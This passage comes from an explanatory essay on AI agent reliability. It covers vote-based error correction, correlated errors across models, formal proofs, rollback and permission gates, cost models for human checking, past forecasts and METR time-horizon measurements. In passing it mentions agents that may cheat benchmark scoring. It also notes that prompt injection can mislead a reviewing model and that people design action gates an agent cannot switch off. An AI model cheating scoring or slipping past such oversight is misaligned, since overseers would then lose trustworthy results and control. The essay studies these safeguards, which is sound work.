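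The researchers supplied the solution, and every step was tiny. They acknowledge these limits, distinguishing insight (working out what to do) from execution (doing it), and they tested only execution. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary from Cognizant's AI lab, where most of the team works, describes MAKER's job as the "flawless execution of a known plan" and names planning and idea generation as the next step.

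In a small pilot, agents chose the steps themselves, although every step still had one correct answer. They proposed ways to break a multiplication into parts, voted on the proposals, then solved the parts and voted on the answers. With enough votes, they got every five-digit multiplication right and reached 95% accuracy on six-digit ones.

A later theoretical paper, *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), compares MAKER to an error-correcting code, in which many small cross-checks keep errors close to zero. The theory doesn't cover agents that debate one another, because their messages can be persuasive even when they're wrong.

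### Harder steps and messier work

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the same approach on a harder puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of pieces swap places along a line by sliding and jumping. It again supplied the method. With 11 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes 143 moves. The model o4-mini solved it 14% of the time when it made each move in isolation, and 76% of the time when a lead of three votes decided each move. With 12 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes 168 moves, and the model solved it only 16% of the time with voting.

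Twenty-five extra moves can't explain that drop. The model made almost no errors on most moves, but it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on those moves even more likely, because the wrong answer will probably win, and adding votes increases its chance of winning. An agent that sees only one position at a time also can't look back and notice that something has gone wrong.

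Pushkin and Abbé's partial remedy starts when the first answers disagree. The model then plans eight moves ahead, from both the current position and the one before it, so that a later contradiction may expose a bad move. This raised success with 12 pieces from 16% to 56%, and o4-mini solved the 13-piece version 76% of the time. The remedy requires extra calls, and it never starts if the first answers all make the same mistake. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models had trouble with different moves, which is a reason to mix models.

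In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) applied voting to office work: reconciling invoices, routing support tickets and analysing contracts. They work for Lyzr, a company with a commercial interest in the result. They report that taking up to 13 votes per action cut the error rate of small models from 5% to 3.4 per million, exactly the manufacturing standard they named their system after.

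That number is hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper. They put the correlation between the errors of different model families at about 0.08. With that correlation, their formula for correlated errors guarantees only that the error rate is below about 0.08 × 5%, or 0.4% of actions. That limit is more than a thousand times the rate they report. At 0.4% per step, a 1,000-step job would succeed about 2% of the time. They acknowledge that voting can't correct a bias all the agents share. In their tests, voting failed when a task was ambiguous or needed specialist knowledge none of the agents had, which is true of plenty of office work.

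Planning was the difficulty in *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (July 2026), in which researchers used an agent to help write a long proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. The agent could prove a well-specified piece and split one that was too large, but people had to decide where to split, which of several routes Lean's library could support, and when to give up on a route. The researchers present this as an observation about one system at one moment, and they expect agents to improve quickly at this kind of judgment.

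### How often models make the same mistake

Asking different models may not remove the shared errors that can limit voting. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Errors were more similar among models from the same company, and among more accurate models, even when those came from different companies and had different designs.

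These percentages cover only the questions that both models missed, so they can't be used directly in the voting calculation. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, came closer to the figure required. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, they looked at every case in which at least one of two models was wrong and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer, correcting for chance and for wrong answers that attract most models. The excess was between 9% and 17% of the maximum possible, depending on how alike the two models were. The one-tenth figure in the worked example is therefore a reasonable guess for pairs of models on exam questions, though a larger panel would have fewer errors common to all its members.

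Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to choose voters that fail differently. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning barely helped. They had more success using a compression program to measure how much one model's text helps to shorten another's, which picks up similarities in how the two models write. The pairs that differed most on this measure had about half as much excess agreement as the most similar pairs, but still made the same mistakes more often than chance would predict.

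Sometimes agreement among models means that the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models missed. Some of these questions were themselves flawed.

Exam questions are harder than moving one disk, and errors on small steps are probably more often slips and less often misunderstandings. Voting is very good at removing slips. When Meyerson and colleagues ran their model twice on 10,000 random moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. But over the full million moves, they found more double errors than they would expect if errors were independent. A pilot test of 10,000 steps can easily miss the rare shared errors that determine whether a much longer job succeeds.

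### Tests and proofs

An automatic check can show that an answer is right, while voting shows only that answers agree, and the check often takes less computation. Suppose a program catches every wrong step in the 1,000-step job and the agent gets up to three independent tries at each step. All three tries fail about once in a million steps, so the job succeeds 99.9% of the time, and the average step takes only 1.01 calls to the model. A check could easily have settled the Hanoi move that needed 18 votes, since a few lines of code can reject a move that puts a large disk on a small one.

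The check has to be thorough. If it misses a tenth of the errors, about 0.1% of steps are still wrong and the job succeeds only 36% of the time, hardly better than voting with shared errors. Software tests often miss errors because they cover only the cases someone thought of.

A test can also show that something is wrong without showing where. *DecompGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design methods for large optimisation problems, found that when an agent's answer scores worse than it should, the agent needs feedback that locates the error, which the score alone doesn't provide. Still, even a check that only accepts or rejects answers is useful to an agent that can try again. According to earlier research that *DecompGym* cites, repeated attempts with a verifier solve more problems, with a similar gain each time the number of attempts doubles.

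A formal proof covers every possible case. When Harmonic's Aristotle system can't find a proof that passes the Lean checker, the user gets an unfinished job, which is much easier to deal with than a convincing false answer. Harmonic has since applied the system to software, and its *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports a score of 96.8% on a code verification benchmark.

Some of this work concerns software people already rely on. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company uses Lean and AI agents to verify its main cryptography library. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that study a codebase, write specifications for it and prove theorems about it with almost no human labour. On three real codebases, they produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems and found bugs in a drone's autopilot.

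A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so any mistake in the specification survives. Microsoft derives its specifications from published cryptographic standards, which are independent of the code. If one agent writes both the code and the specification, it can put the same misunderstanding into both, and the proof will still succeed. Users also have to trust the tools around the proof. For example, slides from Lean (2026) describe privacy software that Amazon's cloud service runs. The software has more than 12,000 lines of proof, but it relies on a custom program to convert the proved version into the one that runs.

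An airline could prove that its agent never changes a booking without the passenger's recorded approval, but not that the passenger and the agent meant the same date by "Friday".

### Undo, permissions and people

A checkpoint is a saved state that an agent can return to after a mistake. If the agent in the example had to start over whenever a final check found an error, it would need about 23,000 attempts on average, or 23 million steps. With a checkpoint and a reliable check every 100 steps, it would need about 2,700 steps in total. With both every ten steps, it would need about 1,100. Few other fixes save so many steps for so little effort, and for work on files or code, version control already lets the agent undo changes. Gumaan's results suggest that the harness should still pass on a short description of what went wrong after a rollback.

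Engineers were building agents this way before the million-step experiment. According to Jacobs in *Software engineer on the real state of AI agents*, Utkarsh Kanwat, a systems engineer who has worked on more than a dozen production systems, divides one agent's work into three to five steps that he can verify separately. Each step has a rollback point and needs a person's confirmation. Kanwat takes this as evidence against fully autonomous agents, because the design works by keeping each autonomous stretch short. An incrementalist could reply that better automatic checks might gradually replace the human confirmations.

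Undo doesn't help with irreversible actions, so the best protection is often to block the agent from taking them. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but trusting the agent no more than an unknown computer account. They want a separate program, which the agent can't switch off, to check every action that affects the outside world.

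Narrow permissions reduce the harm from an agent's errors without changing its error rate. Suppose one in a hundred errors in the 1,000-step job would be severe. That is one step in 10,000, so about 10% of jobs would contain a severe failure. If permissions block 95% of those actions, the figure falls to 0.5%. But permissions also block useful work. Barring an agent from cancelling tickets prevents it from stranding a passenger by cancelling the wrong one, but also from helping a passenger who wants to cancel.

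Disagreement among votes is an easy way to find doubtful cases to hand to a person. If the agent answers each step of the example three times, the answers will differ on about 30 of the 1,000 steps. A person who settles those 30 correctly raises the job's success rate from 74% to 99.9%. In practice, the share of cases a person has to settle can be much larger. In the office tasks that Patel and colleagues studied, about 11% of votes were too close to accept, and in contract analysis 14% were.

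This method doesn't catch shared errors, because a unanimous wrong answer never reaches the person. An agent can also ask for help when it recognises that its reasoning is unsupported, which Pan and colleagues count as reliable behaviour.

### Training the model further

The fixes so far leave the model unchanged, but further training can lower its error rate, and the gain is larger when the system also votes. If training cuts errors in the example from 1% to 0.1% per step, a single run succeeds 37% of the time instead of 0.004%, and a run that takes a majority of three votes at each step succeeds 99.7% of the time. As long as errors are independent, cutting the model's errors tenfold cuts the errors of a three-vote majority a hundredfold. In Karpathy's "march of nines", the whole system could then add nines of reliability about twice as fast as the model inside it.

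Kim and colleagues found that better models also make more similar errors, which offsets some of the gain. Suppose errors fall tenfold while the portion that all voters share doubles, from a tenth to a fifth. The ceiling on the job's success rate then rises from 37% to 82%, a big improvement but well below what it would be if the voters' errors were independent.

Training can remove errors that voting cannot, for instance by teaching a model to read the list of disks from the right end. But it is expensive and can change behaviour that was working. Pan and colleagues treat retraining as a repair and say engineers should then retest every part it affects, because evidence about the old version may no longer hold. Whether the repair also helps with cases outside the training is a separate question.

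### When the gains multiply

Suppose the agent in the example has three safeguards: a set of tests, a second model that reviews its work, and a gate that blocks forbidden actions. Each lets a tenth of the errors through. If they fail independently, one error in a thousand gets past all three, and the 1,000-step job succeeds 99% of the time. If the reviewer misses exactly the errors that the tests miss, the review adds nothing, and the job succeeds 90% of the time. If some errors get past all three for the same reason, a fourth safeguard with the same weakness won't stop them.

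A reviewing model is the most likely weak point. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Prompt injection can have a similar effect, since text that misleads the agent may also mislead a reviewer that reads it. Pan and colleagues warn engineers not to multiply the reliabilities of components without evidence that the components fail independently, and cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. It is better to pair a language model with a database query or a proof checker, because these work in a completely different way.

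Fixes therefore add up best where a program can check each step, the safeguards don't all fail in the same way, and someone can reverse a bad action. Writing code to a clear specification in a sandbox meets all these conditions reasonably well. Rebooking a flight meets most of them, as long as the old seat is still free when somebody notices the mistake. Negotiating with a supplier meets hardly any of them, because no program can tell whether the terms are good, several models may misjudge the supplier in the same way, and a signed contract is binding.

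Developers can sometimes change a job so that it fits the conditions better. An agent that drafts a contract for a person to sign has less autonomy, but its mistakes are easy to undo. Delaying an email by even an hour gives an automated check or a person time to stop it.

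## Deciding in advance what would count as progress

People can fit nearly any news about agents to either view after the fact. If an agent finishes a week's programming overnight, incrementalists can call it progress and skeptics can reply that somebody still had to check the code. A reader who wants to judge between them should work out how low the failure rates have to be for a particular job, and write down what each side expects, before looking at the measurements.

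### What a failure costs and what a check costs

Suppose a company gives an agent a job in which an ordinary failure costs $100 to put right and a severe one costs $1 million. A person can check each result for $10 and catches every failure. The agent has an ordinary failure on 5% of tasks, which costs the company an average of $5 a task if nobody checks. Since a check costs $10, the company can afford at most another $5 a task in severe failures, and $5 is 1/200,000 of $1 million. So the agent may go unchecked only if severe failures come less than once in 200,000 tasks. In general, leaving an agent unchecked makes sense when

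(ordinary failure rate × cost) + (severe failure rate × cost) < cost of a check

Reducing ordinary failures barely changes the limit on severe ones. If ordinary failures fell from 5% to zero, the company could still accept only one severe failure in 100,000 tasks. Being able to undo the damage matters far more. If a backup cuts the cost of a severe failure from $1 million to $10,000, the limit rises to one in 2,000.

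People often have to guess how much damage a failure would do, but even a rough guess shows whether a job needs 99% or 99.999% reliability. Aviation regulators also set limits on failures according to their severity. The US Federal Aviation Administration's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

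Because the formula uses averages, it gives one loss of $1 million the same weight as 10,000 losses of $100, although the single loss could bankrupt a small company. It also leaves out harm to other people unless the company counts it. An airline might count the refund for a cancelled ticket but not the wedding the passenger missed. Real checks also miss some failures. If the reviewer in the example caught ordinary failures but no severe ones, the check would save $5 and cost $10, so it wouldn't be worth buying. That wouldn't make the agent safe to leave alone, and the company might do better not to use it at all.

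Unchecked mistakes can also cause further mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by letting the harm per unreviewed action rise with the share of actions that nobody reviews. The cheapest share to leave unreviewed is then

(c − h) / (2βh)

where c is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action when people review nearly everything else, and β is how steeply that harm rises. Suppose c is $10, h is $6 and β is 1, so that the harm doubles to $12 when people review nothing. Checking every task costs $10 a task and checking none costs $12. Checking two-thirds of them costs about $9.33, which is the cheapest option. Without this spreading, the company should check either everything or nothing.

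Those calculations assume that the company picks tasks to check at random. It can do better if the agent can identify which of its answers are doubtful. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set a reliability target, look for the rule that meets it with the least human review, and then test that rule on new cases. They tried this on audits of patient records, with questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. On their own, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases, and Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%. A target of 76% is low for medical work, but setting it beforehand stops a company from adopting whatever score its favourite agent achieves as the standard.

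Succeeding in a demonstration is much easier than performing reliably. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested 72 combinations of task, model and setup on documents like those that financial firms handle. Of these, 57 got at least one case completely right in one run. Only 32 met a stricter standard, which required 99% accuracy across all cases and repeats, consistent output, genuine citations and a useful statement of confidence. Ahuja based that standard on professional experience and invites others to dispute it.

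The same experiment measured how much of a tool's output a person had to review. When the tool gave no indication of its confidence, the person had to review all of it. When the tool cited sources and stated its confidence, the share fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within 1% in 17 of 20 combinations. Having the tool also check its own work reduced the share to 44%, but took about twice as long and kept errors within that limit in 16 of 20 combinations.

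### Reviewed assistants and human workers

An agent working alone needs to be much more reliable than an assistant whose work somebody reviews. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that gets nine tasks in ten right and fails on the tenth without any pattern. They think people could still use it as an assistant, but shouldn't let it work on its own.

Suppose a person can do a task for $50 or check an assistant's attempt for $10, and redoes the task whenever the attempt is wrong. If we ignore the cost of running the assistant, it saves money when it succeeds more than 20% of the time. If a check costs $45 because the reviewer has to redo most of the thinking, the assistant has to succeed more than 90% of the time. Ahuja similarly says that a tool for pulling figures out of a document pays for itself even if a person checks everything, but a tool for work that depends on judgment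 may not.

This lower bar is safe only if reviewers check the work carefully. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the amount of code people approve doesn't show how closely they read it or how many defects they missed. People check more carefully when checking is easy or when the consequences of a mistake are obvious to them. But nearly all the research on human oversight that the paper draws on predates agents that work on long tasks, so nobody can be sure how well the findings apply to them.

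The company can also compare the agent with the person who would otherwise do the job. If a clerk makes a severe error once in 50,000 tasks, an agent that makes one in 100,000 is an improvement, even though both exceed the limit of one in 200,000 and, by the same formula, should have their work checked.

Few jobs have human error rates as precise as that. Driving comes close, since a little more than one person dies for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, which gives makers of driverless cars a rate to beat. Nobody has counted the errors in most office work, and people also make mistakes when they write the tests. Of the 50 original airline tasks in *τ-bench*, 24 contained errors such as wrong reference answers, according to research that Rabanser and colleagues cite. Ahuja found a mistake in one answer key that had caused two models' correct answers to be marked wrong. A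 company that wants to know whether an agent performs better than its staff will usually have to measure both on the same tasks.

### What each side expects

The predictions below state the two views so that evidence could count against them. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

| What to watch | Skeptics expect | Incrementalists expect |
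|---|---|---|
| Time horizons at 80% or 99% success, compared with those at 50% | Horizons at high success rates fall further behind | They lengthen at least as fast |
| Tasks that are hard to check | Gains stay mostly in code, mathematics and other checkable tasks | Gains reach other work, perhaps a year or two later |
| Fixes in new cases | A fix stops the failure it was made for, and related ones keep appearing | Related failures that nobody tested for also become rarer |
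| Severe incidents per hour of agent work | The rate stays level or rises as agents get more access | The rate falls, even if the total number rises |
| Human supervision | People who supervise less suffer more losses | People supervise less without losing more |

Each row still needs numbers and a date. For the horizons, one starting point is to assume that an agent has the same chance of an error at every step. Its 80% horizon would then always be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. A reader could decide beforehand that if either measured fraction shrinks over the next year, that counts as evidence for the skeptics.

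Some skeptics would reject some rows of the table. The Sikkas' argument concerns language models on their own, so falling incident rates in systems with many safeguards wouldn't contradict it. Rabanser and colleagues would probably accept most of the table, since they have said what would change their minds. Whether Marcus would accept it depends on which systems he counts as language models.

### How far a result should shift the odds

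A result favours one view over another to the extent that it was more likely under that view. To update, a reader multiplies their prior odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods. The likelihoods in this table are invented, and the last column shows what probability a reader who began at 50% should hold after seeing each result alone.

| Result after one year | Chance if incrementalists are right | Chance if skeptics are right | New probability of the incremental view |
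|---|---|---|---|
| Severe incidents per hour fall by half | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| They don't fall by half | 50% | 90% | 36% |
| The 80% horizon keeps pace with the 50% horizon | 60% | 30% | 67% |
| The 50% horizon doubles | 95% | 90% | 51% |

A reader who began at 10% should move to 36% after seeing severe incidents fall by half, still leaning towards the skeptics but much less firmly. If the 80% horizon also kept pace, the figure would rise to 53%, provided the two results are independent. If both came from the same new model, the second would count for less.

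The last row matters because so much AI news resembles it. Both sides expect agents to take on longer tasks, so a longer 50% horizon hardly distinguishes them. Success in mathematics, however spectacular, doesn't distinguish them either, because a failed proof wastes little beyond computing time, whereas a botched bank transfer may cost a lot of money. A single serious incident also fits both views, since incrementalists don't claim that failures have already stopped. Even a growing number of incidents fits both if agents are doing more work.

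### How earlier forecasts did

Marcus deserves credit for putting dates on his predictions. In *Review of past predictions*, on 1 January 2025, he forecast with high confidence that agents would be "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases" that year. Marcus (2025) soon extended the forecast through 2027, and probably through the rest of the decade.

Optimists also made predictions with dates. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. Marcus recalled that summer that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had thought AI would be able to do what a PhD student or early-career professional can do. These predictions didn't come true outside programming. Newport reports in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that no other kind of work got an equivalent of Claude Code,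 and that ChatGPT Agent once spent 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu.

Marcus was therefore closer to the truth about 2025, but it's hard to say how close. He didn't say how low a failure rate would count as reliable or which narrow uses he had in mind, so it's unclear whether programming was one of them. In December, he judged in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions had come true, including the one about agents. Someone satisfied with 95% success on coding tasks might have judged the agent prediction differently.

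Marcus's later writing shows why definitions also need to be fixed in advance. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), he identified that advance as Claude Code and called it a "massive vindication". Leaked source code had shown that the program contained a large block of conventional if-then rules, so he considered it neurosymbolic. By November, according to Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026), he was saying that companies had been surrounding their models with ordinary programming since late 2023 without admitting it.

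He has a point, and he has argued for hybrid systems for decades. But if any model surrounded by ordinary code counts as neurosymbolic, then the agents he dismissed as a dud in 2025 were neurosymbolic too. Under that definition, he could count any agent's failure as evidence against language models and its success as evidence for neurosymbolic AI. He also says that Claude Code is far from perfect and that trustworthy AI still needs explicit knowledge, better reasoning and models of the world. To make a useful forecast, he would need to say how well an agent can do without them.

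Optimists more often change the date by which they expect success. Roberto Pieraccini, who worked on speech recognition in the 1990s, remembers promising every year that natural conversation with machines was a few years away. *The AI Illusion* (Pieraccini, 2026) quotes a summary of Bill Gates's public predictions that speech recognition would become mainstream, variously by 2007, 2002, 2008, 2003, 2010 or 2015. It did arrive, but it took nearly thirty more years and a different technology. Raising or lowering the bar can be legitimate when mistakes become more or less harmful, for example when a company adds a backup, but the reason should have nothing to do with how well the agent just did.

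On capability, however, forecasters have mostly underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18.

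Todd was more bullish than most but predicted only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve anything like a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous open questions that each carry a $1 million prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted such progress in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

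Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median prediction for FrontierMath that year was 40%, against a result of 40.7%, although forecasters underestimated results on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. A few people predicted faster progress than occurred, as in the detailed scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that real progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later revised that to 75%.

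This is good evidence against assuming that whatever agents can't do today will take decades, but weaker evidence about reliability. The forecast most relevant to reliability in Todd's review is about the 80% time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Most forecasters expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it got there in April. That supports the incrementalists, but an agent that succeeds 80% of the time still fails on one task in five. If those were ordinary failures in the $10 example, they would cost an average of $20 a task, so the company would check everything.

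People on both sides have also been too sure of themselves. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. On one question, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right. Anyone who writes down a likelihood for each prediction should probably choose one less extreme than feels right.

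The *State of AI Report*, an annual review that grades its own predictions, makes a more precise forecast in *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). It predicts that an agent will spend a month working for customers and then fail half as often on tasks it hasn't seen before, while still running on the same model. The forecast gives a number and a period, and keeping the same model rules out an upgrade as the explanation, although a strict grader would also want to know which tasks count and how many. Marcus's forecast could be just as precise. He could predict that by the end of 2027, no airline will have an agent that rebooks passengers unchecked while keeping ordinary failures below 5% and severe ones below one in 200,000. Someone would also have to agree to count the failures, since confirming such a low rate of severe ones takes hundreds of thousands of tasks.

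### Why growing use doesn't show reliability

The easiest numbers to find measure how much people use agents, and they are easily mistaken for evidence of trustworthiness. Anthropic's study of autonomy, published in February 2026, has the most detail. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of stretches in which Claude Code worked without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, though the median stretch was about 45 seconds. New users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

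Anthropic found that the longest stretches of autonomous work grew steadily and didn't jump when new models came out. This suggests that much of the change came from users, who trusted the agent more or tried more ambitious projects. The company concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. That may be true, but the public data measure how much freedom people gave the agent and not what they lost by it.

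Figures from Anthropic's own staff come closer to the last prediction in the table of what each side expects. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. People supervised less and got better results, as incrementalists would predict. But a Claude model judged which tasks had succeeded, the users worked for the company that makes the agent, and a higher success rate doesn't rule out an occasional disaster. Programming is also unusually easy to test, and Anthropic expects trust to grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's work can take a lot of effort.

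The study also looked at nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, which Anthropic regards as an overestimate, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Even at that low rate, an agent would have to be very reliable to meet a strict standard. If each job takes 100 actions, the agent takes an average of 0.8 irreversible actions per job. To keep severe failures below one in 200,000 jobs, it would have to get fewer than one in 160,000 irreversible actions severely wrong, even if every other action were harmless.

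Use has kept growing since then. The share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to a later Anthropic report. Some of this growth surely reflects better agents, but companies can also have reasons to use agents they haven't properly checked. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that as automation gets cheaper and expert checking gets more expensive, firms face pressure to deploy work nobody has verified, and hidden risks build up.

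People would probably stop using an agent that failed them every day, so growing use is some evidence that ordinary failures are tolerable. But severe failures can be too rare for most users to notice. If an agent destroys something important once in 10,000 tasks, about 90% of people who give it 1,000 tasks will never see it happen. Most of them could honestly recommend the agent, even though its rate of severe failures is 20 times what the company in the example could accept.

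## Measuring how success falls as tasks get longer

Measuring how often agents fail requires giving them fixed tasks and counting the failures, because figures on use don't show this. The count depends heavily on how long the tasks are. An agent that nearly always fixes a nine-minute bug may fail most of the time on a two-day project. METR built the best-known measurements of agents around this relationship, including the 80% time horizon that the forecasters in Todd's review were trying to predict.

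### How METR finds a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, because the person has to work out the rules from examples. Making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster without breaking it takes eight hours.

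METR hired skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on most of these tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks.

An agent then attempts each task several times in separate runs. The original study used about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six. A program marks each run as a success or a failure, and human reviewers examine any run in which the agent may have cheated the scoring. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

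chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. METR takes the 80% horizon from the same curve, as the task length at which the chance of success is 80%. This length is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and about a tenth if β is 0.6, where success falls more gradually.

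A 12-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster. Doing many short tasks in a row doesn't give an agent a longer horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

An agent can also be reliable on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours, on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, running each task six times. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company whose work resembles the first third could therefore expect a success rate well above 50%. How far above is unclear, because an agent with a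 90% chance of success on a task would succeed in all six runs more than half the time.

### The latest figures

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes, and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled every 207 days since 2019. Progress has since sped up. METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review's coverage, gives a doubling time of four months and reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. At that rate, horizons grow eightfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older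 rate.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the highest result on the earlier set of tasks, reaching about 16 hours in the spring of 2026. That was the limit of what those tasks could measure, and METR labels anything above 16 hours unreliable. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Todd has estimated 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models available this autumn. That figure is a projection from an index of the general capability of Anthropic's models, not a test result.

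METR's November update added tasks that would take people much longer than the old ones, and some that require judgment. One of the judgment tasks asked models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

METR also says that within a year, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations. This seems slightly inconsistent with none of the designs being useful, unless the bar is lower than usefulness. Still, it is a real improvement at work that no program can score, where incrementalists expected gains to come later than in code. But the result covers only one kind of task, scored by one organisation's staff. Kapoor, who welcomed the new tasks, told MIT Technology Review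 that he wasn't surprised the models fell short on them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

### If every minute carries the same risk

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that success falls with task length because an agent has the same small chance, λ, of failing in each minute of work the task would take a human. The agent then completes a t-minute task with probability (1 − λ)^t, which is almost exactly e^(−λt) when λ is small. This has the same form as LeCun's formula for compounding errors, with minutes of human work in place of tokens.

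The longest task that the agent completes with probability p is then ln(1/p)/λ minutes. Dividing one horizon by another cancels λ, so the ratios come out the same for every agent, good or bad:

- 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon = ln(1/0.8) / ln(1/0.5) = 0.223/0.693 = 0.32
- 99% horizon ÷ 50% horizon = ln(1/0.99) / ln(1/0.5) = 0.01005/0.693 = 1/69

By this calculation, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of just under four hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes.

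The model also explains why an agent with a time horizon of one day can't do two days' work as reliably by doing a day's work twice. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right has only a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right.

Ord found that the constant-risk curve fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve, even though it has one number to adjust instead of two. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this was close enough to the 0.32 expected under constant risk, given how noisy the data were. He took the fit as indirect evidence that a long task is a series of smaller ones, that failing any of them fails the whole task, and that agents at the time weren't very good at recovering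 from earlier mistakes.

A constant risk of failure during a task would be fairly encouraging for incrementalists. If horizons also keep doubling every four months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about two years after the 50% horizon did, and each further nine of reliability would take another 13 months. Karpathy's "march of nines" similarly assumes that each nine takes a fixed amount of work. Even 99.999%, the top of the range that Rabanser and colleagues want for high-stakes work, would come between five and six years after 50%.

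### Risk that seems to fall

Newer results fit the constant-risk model less well. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Under constant risk, the 80% horizon would be nearly four hours.

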